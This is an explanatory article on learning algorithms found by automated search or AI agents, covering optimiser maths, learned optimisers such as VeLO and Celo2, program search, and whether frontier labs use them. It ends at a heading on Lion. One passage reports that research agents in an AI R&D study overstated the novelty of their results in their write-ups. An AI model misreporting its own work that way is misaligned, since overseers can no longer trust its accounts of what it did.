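# Learning algorithms invented by AI and their adoption at frontier labs

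## What a learning algorithm is and what counts as an AI inventing one

A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses data or experience to change a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what a neural network computes. People wrote the learning algorithms behind almost every well-known AI system. Since the 2010s, researchers have also used computers to search for better ones, at first with neural networks and evolutionary search, and more recently with language models that write and test training code. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that take their own weights as input and predict changes to them.

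Frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the best available capability, have an interest in such work because a rule that reaches the same quality in fewer steps saves compute on every later model. The question is whether the leading labs have adopted a training rule that a machine found to train their main models.

### Loss, gradient and update

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 3.0 if it was one in twenty.

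The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss changes when that parameter increases slightly. Calculating it from all the data at every step would take far too much computation, so training code estimates it from a small sample called a batch. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) used batches of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 524,288 tokens per step. To check that a model has learned something general, researchers measure its validation loss, which is the loss on text it did not train on. Most comparisons between learning algorithms for language models rely mainly on validation loss.

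The simplest rule moves every parameter a little way against its gradient. Momentum, which *A Tour of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2026) traces to Boris Polyak's work of 1964, adds a memory of earlier steps:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, m_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient on the current batch, $m_t$ for the accumulated gradients and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales each step. The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the accumulated gradients carries over to the next step. At $\beta = 0$ this is plain gradient descent. At 0.9, gradients that keep pointing the same way build up, and gradients that alternate in direction largely cancel.

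All parameters share one step size in that rule. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba proposed in 2014, gives each parameter its own. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, then changed how Adam handles weight decay, a steady pull of the parameters towards zero, and called the result AdamW. In the form now common, one step is:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1\, m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2\, v_{t-1}$$

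$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

Now $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient and $v_t$ a running average of its square, with separate values for every parameter. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly past values fade from the averages; Loshchilov and Hutter list 0.9 and 0.999. The versions with hats correct for both averages starting at zero. The strength of the weight decay is $\lambda$, and $\epsilon$, a tiny constant such as $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero.

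If one parameter's gradient is always 0.001 and another's is always 10, the fraction in the last line is close to 1 for both, so weight decay aside, both move by about $\eta$ at each step. A third parameter, whose gradient alternates between +10 and −10, has an average gradient near zero and barely moves. The decay term, which pulls parameters towards zero, is outside the fraction because if it were added to the gradient, the division by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ would weaken it for parameters with large gradients.

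The optimiser is the part of a learning algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes, and an update rule is the formula for one such change. AdamW long served as the default optimiser for language models, though not because of any proof that it was the best rule. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) counts Adam and a variant of it among the most widely used optimisers for leading language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The paper also proves that, on a class of simple quadratic problems, Adam converges to the right answer only if the data are symmetrically distributed.

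A new rule can also be a very small change to an existing one. Apte multiplied the decay term by the current learning rate divided by its peak value and left the rest of the recipe alone. The recipe used Muon, a human-designed optimiser that has replaced AdamW in many training runs since 2025. On a model of about 932 million parameters, the changed version reached the old version's best validation loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. The speedup is the baseline's steps divided by the new method's steps at equal loss, which here is about 1.4.

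### Pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning

Labs train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text, and according to Apte the largest models with a public recipe are trained on tens of trillions of tokens. Pretraining nearly always uses this next-token loss, so people looking for a better pretraining algorithm mostly look for a better optimiser.

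Post-training continues training the same parameters on narrower material: worked examples of good answers, human judgements of which of two answers is better, and tasks with checkable results. The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* says that models learn broad general knowledge first and specific domains afterwards, and reports that some researchers, including Amazon's David Luan, doubt that this order makes sense. Post-training leaves the choice of loss much more open than pretraining does, so a machine search has more possible losses to explore.

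Reinforcement learning, which labs use heavily in post-training, replaces the correct answer with a reward. The model acts as a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The basic policy-gradient method moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

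where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the model's own attempts and $A$, the advantage, measures how much better an attempt turned out than expected. Suppose a model answers the same mathematics question eight times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.375. A simple estimate of the advantage is then +0.625 for every token of a right answer, which becomes more likely, and −0.375 for every token of a wrong one. There is a lot to decide here besides the optimiser. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, split an update rule for reinforcement learning into what the agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions, and note that researchers had found all the existing rules by hand.

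### The inner loop, the outer loop and the bill

An automated search for a learning algorithm runs one training process inside another. The inner loop trains a model with a candidate algorithm. The outer loop looks at how the model turned out and changes the algorithm. Hospedales and colleagues write this as a nested problem, here in slightly simplified form:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathcal{L}^{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega),\, D_i^{\text{val}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}^{\text{task}}\big(\theta,\, \omega,\, D_i^{\text{train}}\big)$$

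$\omega$ is the learning algorithm, or the part of it that can change. The right-hand side represents using that algorithm to train parameters $\theta$ on the training data $D_i^{\text{train}}$ for each of $M$ tasks. The left-hand side represents choosing the $\omega$ whose trained models have the best total score on the validation data $D_i^{\text{val}}$. In practice, training stops after a set number of steps, before reaching the exact minimum.

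Searching for a learning algorithm takes a lot of compute because scoring each candidate once requires a whole training run. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang et al., 2023) describes the search at Google that produced the optimiser Lion. To limit the compute, the researchers tested candidates on models that finish training within 20 minutes on a single chip. Each search still evaluated 20,000 to 30,000 candidates, and the whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days. Training the target models could need more than 10,000 times as much compute as training the test models, using 512 chips of a newer type for days. At that size, testing 25,000 candidates for just one day each would take 12.8 million chip-days.

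Other searches have used as much compute or more. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months (TPUs are Google's AI chips). In reinforcement learning, the inner loop also has to simulate a world for the agent to act in. Discovering one such rule took 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller-scale attempt at the same procedure. Language models reduce the number of candidates, but testing each one takes as much compute as before. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts a typical search with language models at tens of candidates, compared with 30,000 for a single run of the search behind Lion.

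Nearly every search ranks candidate algorithms by testing them on small models, but the ranking often doesn't hold for large ones. Hospedales and colleagues call this failure meta-overfitting, meaning that the algorithm works well on the tasks used in the search but less well on others.

### Four kinds of machine invention

A learned optimiser is a neural network that takes in gradients and outputs parameter updates. Metz and colleagues start from plain gradient descent, which they write as a function with one adjustable number, $U(g;\alpha) = \alpha g$. They replace this function with a network that has many adjustable numbers, which the outer loop trains. The algorithm that the search discovers is stored in the network's weights, and nobody can read it as a formula.

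Program search writes the rule as readable code. In Chen and colleagues' version, each candidate is a short list of assignments built from 45 common mathematical functions. The search inserts, deletes or alters a line at random, trains a small model with the result, and uses the better performers as starting points for further changes. The result is a few lines of code that a person can simplify and paste into another project.

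A language model can replace random mutation in the search for new algorithms. Researchers show it the code for a loss function and the scores of earlier attempts. It writes a new loss function, and a fixed script trains a model with it and returns the score. Loss functions suit this method because they are short. Goldie and colleagues found that language models need few trials to produce effective reinforcement learning algorithms, as long as they start from a good one. People still decide which component to change and how to test it.

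A research agent makes those decisions too. It is a language model that proposes changes to training code, runs the experiments and chooses what to try next. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each, asked for a new post-training technique, and left every decision to them, from the first idea to when to give up. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains that older methods work within a space that people defined in advance, whereas an agent can try anything it can describe in words and run as code.

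These categories overlap. *OPTScientist* (2026) uses a team of agents to search over short optimiser programs in a restricted language, whose compiler rejects many invalid candidates before they are used in training. Goldie and colleagues also describe how researchers condensed a trained network by hand into a formula, Discovered Policy Optimisation. "Machine-discovered" covers all these cases because an automated search or an AI system found the rule, however much people helped set up the search or tidy the result.

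To count as an invention, the rule does have to be new. Owen and Bye measured two agents against a human technique that the underlying models had never seen, and the one small improvement an agent made seems to have come from copying methods it already knew. Both agents overstated the novelty of their work in their write-ups, so an agent's own account of what it invented is weak evidence.

### Tuning, architecture search and faster code

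The learning rate, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\lambda$ in AdamW are hyperparameters, numbers that someone sets before training starts. Hyperparameter tuning looks for good values without changing the formula. *A Bridge Between Hyperparameter Optimization and Learning-to-learn* (2017) shows that gradient-based tuning and learning to learn share the same two-level formulation, so the mathematics does not cleanly separate them.

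*Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is a hard case, in which an agent rewrites the optimiser's source code during a single training run. On a small Amharic language model, the agent reduced the error from the official recipe's 83.48 bits per sentence to 81.11. Trying different learning rates without the agent brought the official recipe to 80.89, and adding the agent to that tuned recipe reduced the error only slightly further, to 80.73. Ordinary tuning could therefore have produced most of the gain in this case. The agent also keeps nothing from one run to the next, so the method produces no fixed rule for another lab to adopt.

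Architecture search changes the network itself, for instance how many layers it has and how they connect. Sources differ on whether architecture is part of the learning algorithm. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts architectures, and even the tokenizers that cut text into tokens, as part of the core learning algorithm. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) treats data, architectures and learning algorithms as separate components, and this narrower sense is more useful for asking who wrote the training rule. In *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), the company doubleAI describes an agent it built that reads a network's internal state during training and then changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. Only a new objective or update rule is a new learning algorithm in this sense, and a gain from the whole system is little evidence that either one helped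 until someone tests them separately.

Low-level code is usually easier to distinguish from a learning algorithm. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes KernelEvolve, a system at Meta in which agents write kernels. Kernels are small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a particular chip. A faster kernel saves money and time, but the model still learns by the same rule. The same is true of the kernels that AlphaEvolve, a code-writing system from Google DeepMind, improved for training Gemini.

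Polar Express is a less clear case. Muon approximates a matrix operation by applying a polynomial several times, and Polar Express provides the best coefficients for each round. A team that included mathematicians at the Flatiron Institute in New York worked out these coefficients, though a machine could have done so. They are now a core part of Muon, according to the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026). Better coefficients slightly change each update, which a faster kernel is not meant to do. But they still approximate the same rule, so they belong with numerical routines rather than new learning algorithms.

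### When a method is standard

A method is standard at frontier labs when most of the leading labs have documented its use in their flagship training runs. A technical report, released code or an on-the-record statement from the lab counts as documentation. A flagship run produces the lab's main general-purpose model, not a small research model or a specialised system.

Publication is weak evidence that labs have adopted an algorithm. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, observe that AdamW remained the dominant pretraining optimiser despite many papers promising speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over it. When they tuned ten optimisers with equal care, the best group's speedup over AdamW fell from 1.4 times on models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, so labs that ignored those papers may have had good reason to.

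Chen and colleagues report that Google uses Lion to train a model that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. This is commercial use, but it is little evidence of how Google trains its flagship language models. Documented use in one lab's flagship run would be much stronger evidence, because it would show that the rule works at full scale. However, a single lab could have its own reasons for using the rule, such as its hardware or existing code.

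Success in a contest counts for less than any of these. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by AI agents at a speedrun, a public contest to reach a fixed validation loss in the fewest steps or the least time. The company, which ran the attempts, is not strongly convinced that methods from such a contest would scale or be used in real training.

The test depends on what labs choose to publish, which is a serious weakness. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. A lab that found a better optimiser by machine would have strong commercial reasons to keep it secret. Documents can therefore show that a machine-discovered method has spread, but labs may be using one even if no document mentions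 it.

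## Neural networks trained to update other networks, 2016 to 2026

In 1990, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed learning simple update rules. In 2000, Runarsson and Jonsson replaced such a rule with a small neural network, an early form of learned optimiser. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues brought the idea to modern deep learning in 2016 with *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, which trained a recurrent network to update another network's weights in place of a hand-designed optimiser such as Adam.

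### A recurrent network as the optimiser

Their optimiser is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which means that it carries an internal state from one step to the next. It has two layers of 20 units. At each training step, the LSTM handles every parameter separately. It takes in that parameter's gradient and the state it stored for that parameter at the previous step, and outputs an update and a new state:

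$$(u_t, h_{t+1}) = m(g_t, h_t;\, \omega), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + u_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient, $h_t$ the stored state, $u_t$ the update and $\omega$ the LSTM's weights. All parameters share the same $\omega$, so one small LSTM can update a model of any size. Each parameter has its own state, which lets the LSTM accumulate information about past gradients, as momentum does.

The outer loop trains the LSTM itself, a process called meta-training. It runs a training run with the current LSTM and adds up the model's losses along the way:

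$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{meta}}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(\theta_t)\right]$$

The average is over random problems of the same kind, such as different initial weights. Each $\theta_t$ depends on $\omega$ through all the earlier updates, so backpropagation can trace the losses back through the training run to the LSTM's weights. Adam then adjusts those weights to reduce the sum. The sum includes the loss at every step because, if it included only the final loss, only the last step would give the LSTM a training signal.

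On a small classifier of handwritten digits, with one hidden layer of 20 units, the LSTM reached a lower loss in 100 steps than Adam and three other standard optimisers with tuned learning rates. It kept its lead when the researchers doubled the number of units, added a second layer or extended training to 200 steps. But when they changed the classifier's activation function from a sigmoid to ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the LSTM no longer worked, although an engineer would expect Adam to cope with that change.

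### Why meta-training is hard

Runs of 100 steps are very short compared with Apte's 264,000. Backpropagating through a run that long would mean storing every intermediate state, and the resulting gradient would probably be useless. It contains products of the form

$$\prod_{i=k+1}^{T} \frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial \theta_{i-1}}$$

which measure how a small change at step $k$ carries through to step $T$. If each factor enlarges the change by 1%, then 2,000 steps multiply it by about 440 million. If each factor shrinks it by 1%, about two billionths of it remain. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, give this as the reason that researchers have largely stopped using backpropagation for long runs.

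Andrychowicz and colleagues cut each run into pieces of 20 steps and backpropagated within each piece. This saves memory but biases the meta-gradient, the gradient of the outer loss with respect to $\omega$. The meta-gradient includes only an update's effects within its piece, so meta-training favours updates that lower the loss quickly, even if they do harm later.

Evolution strategies avoid backpropagating through the run at all. The outer loop adds a random disturbance $\epsilon_i$ to the optimiser's weights, subtracts the same disturbance from a second copy, trains a model with each and compares the losses:

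$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \epsilon_i \left[\mathcal{L}^{\text{meta}}(\omega+\epsilon_i) - \mathcal{L}^{\text{meta}}(\omega-\epsilon_i)\right]$$

$P$ is the number of pairs and $\sigma$ is the typical size of a disturbance. The estimate is unbiased for a smoothed version of the loss, but it is noisy, and each pair requires two training runs. A later variant, persistent evolution strategies, updates the optimiser after each short piece of a training run and avoids the bias this would otherwise cause by keeping a running sum of all the disturbances since the run began.

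Even a perfect meta-gradient only improves the optimiser on its meta-training tasks. When a run is longer than those tasks, small errors accumulate and take the model into states that did not occur in meta-training. With a larger model or a different architecture, the states can be unfamiliar from the first step.

### VeLO

Metz and colleagues, then at Google, tried to solve the transfer problem with scale. In their optimiser, VeLO, an LSTM with 512 units reads summary statistics for each tensor (roughly one layer's block of weights): the spread of the parameters, running averages of the gradients, the recent course of the loss and the fraction of the run completed. It uses these to set the weights of a much smaller network with two hidden layers of four units. The small network runs once for every parameter and outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$. The update is proportional to $d\,e^{0.001m}$,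 scaled by the size of the tensor's parameters and by a step size from the LSTM. Because a model has far fewer tensors than parameters, putting most of the complexity in the LSTM limits the extra computation.

VeLO has no learning rate to tune, but the user must set the number of training steps in advance. It learned to adjust its step sizes according to the fraction of the run completed, raising them early and shrinking them towards the end.

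A generator produced the meta-training tasks by randomly choosing a type of network, a dataset, and details such as width, depth and activation function. The types included image classifiers, small language models, autoencoders and other learned optimisers. Random alterations, such as rescaled weights or lower numerical precision, added variety. To save compute, the researchers trained another network to predict how long each task would take and sampled quick tasks more often. They used evolution strategies to estimate the meta-gradient from complete runs, scoring each run by its final training loss. Meta-training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 TPUs around the world.

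The main benchmark had 83 small tasks, each taking less than an hour to train on one chip. VeLO beat Adam on all of them, even when Adam's learning rate was tuned. Adam needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss on about half the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. One run of VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of NAdamW, a variant of AdamW, on more than 85% of the tasks. These tasks resembled the ones VeLO was meta-trained on, so it should do better on them than on less familiar tasks. VeLO also matched or beat the best of 20 tuned Adam runs on five of six larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks.

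Metz and colleagues report that VeLO loses its advantage on larger models and falls behind hand-designed optimisers beyond about 500 million parameters. On image models, it matched a heavily tuned Adam at smaller sizes, began to fall behind at about 300 million parameters and did clearly worse at 650 million. A language model with 100 million parameters diverged in many runs until the researchers added weight decay. The largest language model they trained with VeLO had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens. That single run was unstable, and step for step it did worse than a run with Adafactor, an untuned hand-designed optimiser, even though VeLO had four times the batch size.

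VeLO's performance also worsened as training runs approached 200,000 steps. Its original meta-training used runs of up to 20,000 steps, and later fine-tuning used runs of up to 200,000. On one task, predicting the properties of materials, VeLO was far ahead of a tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps, but runs of 200,000 or more ended with a worse result than shorter ones.

VeLO also performed poorly when continuing from a partly trained model. The loss jumped as soon as it took over from another optimiser. This is a serious drawback for post-training, which always starts from pretrained weights.

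### An independent test

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues tested VeLO against five hand-designed optimisers at default settings on four MLCommons tasks: classifying images, predicting ad clicks, reconstructing medical scans and predicting molecular properties. For each task, they set a target based on the best optimiser's typical result after 75% of the budget, and measured how long each optimiser took to reach it. Scores could range from 0, for an optimiser that never reached a target, to 1, for one that was fastest on every task.

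| Optimiser | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, told to expect 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Adam reached all four training targets within the time limit, and VeLO reached one. This is a poor result for an optimiser whose meta-training rewarded low training loss. VeLO was also not free of tuning, because its results depended on the number of steps it was given as input. With the full number, it reached the training target on molecules but missed the one on advertisement clicks, and with 75% of that number, it reached the target on clicks but missed the one on molecules.

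The paper concludes that VeLO does not train faster, but on its validation scores VeLO beat every hand-designed optimiser when compared by time. Rezk and colleagues suggest that this happened because models overfit on several of the tasks. Lowering the training loss further then makes results on new data worse, so a weaker optimiser can score better. If so, the advantage would matter little in language-model pretraining, where a model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times. None of the four tasks involved a language model, so the test adds nothing to what Metz and colleagues found about VeLO at the scale of language-model pretraining.

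### Cheaper meta-training and larger models

Later researchers abandoned enormous amounts of meta-training and tried to design optimisers that would transfer better. In 2024 Benjamin Thérien and colleagues proposed μLO, which combines a learned optimiser with maximal update parametrisation, a set of rules that scale initial weights and step sizes with a network's width. The rules are meant to ensure that what works on a narrow network also works on a wide one.

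Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025) separated the update rule from the learning-rate schedule in *Celo*. They meta-trained a small network to produce updates, froze it, and then meta-trained an LSTM to set the overall step size. To get more variety from a few tasks, they divided a model's initial weights by a random number and multiplied them by the same number whenever the model used them, which changes the gradients but not the initial outputs. Meta-training took 24 GPU-hours, and Celo outperformed VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimisers on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks. It did not generalise to large models, and its developers later blamed the learned schedule.

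Its successor, Celo2, therefore leaves the learning rate to the user. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) meta-trained it in 4.5 GPU-hours on four image-classification tasks with 8-by-8-pixel images. A network with eight units per layer computes an update for each weight matrix. Celo2 then approximately orthogonalises the update, as Muon does, and rescales it to a fixed size. AdamW updates the remaining parameters, including the embeddings.

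The largest language model trained with Celo2 in the Celo2 paper had 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times the size of the meta-training tasks. The run was stable and ended with a lower loss than runs with AdamW or VeLO. But it used only about 13 billion tokens, so it is weak evidence of how Celo2 would perform on tens of trillions.

The learned network may account for little of this. On a model with 124 million parameters, the researchers compared Muon, which orthogonalises momentum, with a version of Celo2 that differed only in orthogonalising the learned network's output instead. The final losses were 3.35636 for Muon and 3.35588 for Celo2, a gap too small to justify replacing a formula with a neural network.

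Huang and colleagues looked for the remaining weakness in how researchers meta-train these optimisers. Celo2's meta-training runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps, drawn on a logarithmic scale, so half of them ended before about step 450. Every run also started from random weights, so meta-training covered the beginning of training far more than the end. Huang and colleagues' method, ELO, saves the state at which a run reached its lowest loss and starts 80% of later runs from a saved state. This exposes the optimiser to difficult late stages before it can handle them, so at first it learns to imitate a hand-designed optimiser. As meta-training goes on, it is scored less on imitation and more on how well the model trains.

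Muon was the best optimiser for Celo2 to imitate. The ELO version of Celo2 then beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, it still beat the original Celo2, but Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers transfer less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They expect larger-scale meta-training to help, but have not had the compute to try it.

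A smaller design from October 2026, described in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026), stores averages of past gradients from separate stretches of training. A network with about 37,000 parameters decides how much each average should count, for groups of up to 256 parameters at a time. The largest language model it was tested on was BERT-Base, with 109.5 million parameters, where it tied with Adam at a loss of 7.410. The tie is weak evidence of successful transfer, because it seems likely that neither optimiser trained BERT-Base properly. Both got a model of 4.4 million parameters to a loss below 3.8, and a much larger model should do better than that.

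Choi and colleagues also ran a rare side-by-side test of learned optimisers, only one of which they had developed. On a language model with 6.85 million parameters, VeLO reached a loss of 4.229, their own optimiser 4.280 and untuned Adam 4.285. Celo2 and μLO did worse, at 4.540 and 4.543. The test put Celo2 at a disadvantage, because it expects tuning but ran with a single recommended learning rate. Still, VeLO did best on a small model and Celo2 did better than VeLO on a large one, which suggests that no learned optimiser yet works well across all model sizes.

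### Costs in a large run

Adam needs memory for three numbers per parameter: the parameter itself and two running averages. Celo2 needs about five, according to Moudgil and colleagues, mainly because it tracks momentum over three time spans. At four bytes per number, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 2 terabytes with Celo2, compared with 1.2 with Adam.

The extra computation depends heavily on the setup. VeLO takes about 46 times as long per parameter as plain gradient descent, but in a large run the optimiser accounts for only a small part of each step. Metz and colleagues estimated that VeLO would add an overhead of roughly 2% to training PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, if the chips shared the optimiser's work. In their own experiments, the overhead ranged from almost nothing to 100%, largely because of inefficient code. Rezk and colleagues measured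 steps about 39% longer than with a hand-designed optimiser on advertisement clicks and found no real difference on medical scans. Celo2 runs take about 1.3 times as long as Adam runs because of the orthogonalisation; the learned network alone adds almost nothing.

A bigger problem may be that nobody can interpret the learned rule. If a run with AdamW becomes unstable, an engineer can inspect the two running averages and work out why a parameter moved as it did. VeLO's step sizes can differ by a factor of a million between tensors of the same model, and no formula explains why. Its loss may also stay flat or even rise partway through a healthy run, because meta-training rewarded only the final loss. An engineer watching an expensive run could not easily tell this from a failure. When VeLO diverged on the language model with 100 million parameters, the researchers saw that the model's internal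 values kept growing. They fixed this symptom by adding weight decay outside the learned rule, which introduced a setting to tune even though VeLO was meant to need no tuning.

None of the work on VeLO, Celo2 or ELO reports using a learned optimiser to train a production model. Moudgil and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that practical adoption of learned optimisers had been limited, and hoped later versions would be used directly to train large general-purpose models. In July 2026 Huang and colleagues still described hand-designed optimisers as dominant in practice.

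## Automated search for optimiser formulas, 2017 to 2023

A formula avoids several of the problems that have kept learned optimisers out of large training runs. Engineers can interpret and copy it easily, and it doesn't need a second network running beside the model. It also has far fewer parameters than a network, so it has less room to overfit the small tasks used in the search.

Automated search for learning rules dates from at least 1994, when Samy Bengio and colleagues evolved a rule for a network of four neurons. A similar study in 2016 still used networks with around 100 weights. Between 2017 and 2023, three Google projects, all with Quoc Le as a co-author, searched for formulas that would work on much larger models.

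### Neural Optimizer Search

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the controller, to write update rules for others. The controller was an LSTM with 150 units. It picked two inputs, a function to apply to each, and an operation to combine the results:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\; b\big(u_1(x_1),\, u_2(x_2)\big)$$

The inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be the gradient, running averages of its powers, the sign of either, a constant, or a complete Adam step. The functions $u_1$ and $u_2$ included square roots and exponentials, and $b$ could be addition, multiplication or division. For example, dividing the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient gives Adam. The controller could use the result in another round of choices, up to four rounds in total. The researchers gave the controller only some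 of these options at a time, which left between a million and 100 billion possible rules.

The researchers scored each rule by using it to train a two-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They tried seven learning rates briefly, then trained for five passes through the data with the best one. The classifier's accuracy on 5,000 held-out images was the controller's reward, so reinforcement learning made the controller more likely to write rules like the successful ones. Each test took less than ten minutes, and a search on 100 ordinary processors usually finished within a day. The researchers then tested dozens of the best rules by training a much larger network with each for 300 passes, to find which still worked well.

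Many of the controller's rules contained the product $\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)$, where $m$ is the running average of the gradient $g$. The product is +1 if the current gradient points the same way as the average and −1 if it points the other way. Two rules built on it were PowerSign and AddSign:

$$\text{PowerSign: } e^{\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}\, g \qquad\qquad \text{AddSign: } \big(1+\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)\big)\, g$$

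PowerSign multiplies a parameter's gradient by about 2.72 when the gradient has the same sign as its running average, and divides it by the same number when the signs differ. AddSign doubles the gradient when the signs match and skips the parameter for that step when they differ. Both rules store one running average per parameter, while Adam stores two.

The results were mixed. With a constant learning rate, variants of the two rules trained an image model with 9 million parameters to 94.4% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the best standard optimisers. But people normally lower the learning rate during training, and when Bello and colleagues did so, plain gradient descent matched the new rules at about 95.4%. PowerSign raised Google's translation system from 24.5 to 25.0 on BLEU, a score for similarity to human translations. On a language model with 10 million parameters, Adam did better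 than PowerSign, reaching a perplexity of 63.3 compared with 64.8. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The researchers had tuned that model's settings using Adam, which may explain part of the gap.

Six years later Chen and colleagues tested both rules on vision transformers, image models with the same basic design as language models. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every optimiser. On the smaller of two models, PowerSign and AddSign each reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, while AdamW reached 78.9%. Both rules also trailed AdamW on the larger model. They did find some use in research, where *Optimizer Amalgamation* (2022) included them among six formulas it used to train a learned optimiser.

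### AutoML-Zero

The controller in Neural Optimizer Search could combine running averages but couldn't change how they were calculated. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed almost every such restriction and tried to evolve the entire learning algorithm, including the model. Each candidate was a program with three parts. Setup filled the memory with starting values, Predict calculated an answer, and Learn used the right answer to update the memory. The programs used 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as adding vectors or taking a sine. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives, so a program could use gradients only if it evolved a way to calculate them.

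The search started with a population of empty programs. It repeatedly drew a few at random, copied the best of those with a random change, and discarded the oldest program in the population. Even for fitting a linear relationship, with the search limited to the necessary operations, only about one random program in ten million did better than the textbook method. This evolutionary search found such programs five times as efficiently as random sampling, and its advantage grew on harder tasks. The search was practical only because the tasks were small enough for one processor core to test thousands of programs per second.

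One experiment used data generated by small random neural networks. When the search used a single dataset, the evolved program stored the generating network's weights as constants. When it used 100 datasets with different weights, constants no longer worked, and evolution produced a two-layer network with correct code for backpropagation. For this experiment, the search could use only the operations that such a network needs, which makes the result less surprising.

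They then allowed a wider choice of operations and searched for programs that could tell two classes of CIFAR-10 images apart, using 10,000 processes at once. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same total compute. It added noise to its inputs, rescaled each gradient to a fixed length and made its predictions with the sum of its weights over all steps. All three techniques are similar to ones designed by people. The two-layer network was also a weak baseline, since the best image models of the time relied on convolution, which the search space could not express.

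The most useful finding for later work was that the search tasks strongly shaped the result. A learning rate that fell over time evolved in all 30 runs when Real and colleagues allowed only ten passes through the data, but in just three of 30 when they allowed 100. An optimiser evolved on short training runs may therefore contain features that help only in short training runs.

Reading the programs took a lot of human work. A program might compute its learning rate as the product of a vector with itself, because that product happened to have a good value on the search tasks. The product would have a different value on other tasks, so the researchers had to find such lines by hand and replace them with constants they could tune.

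### The search that found Lion

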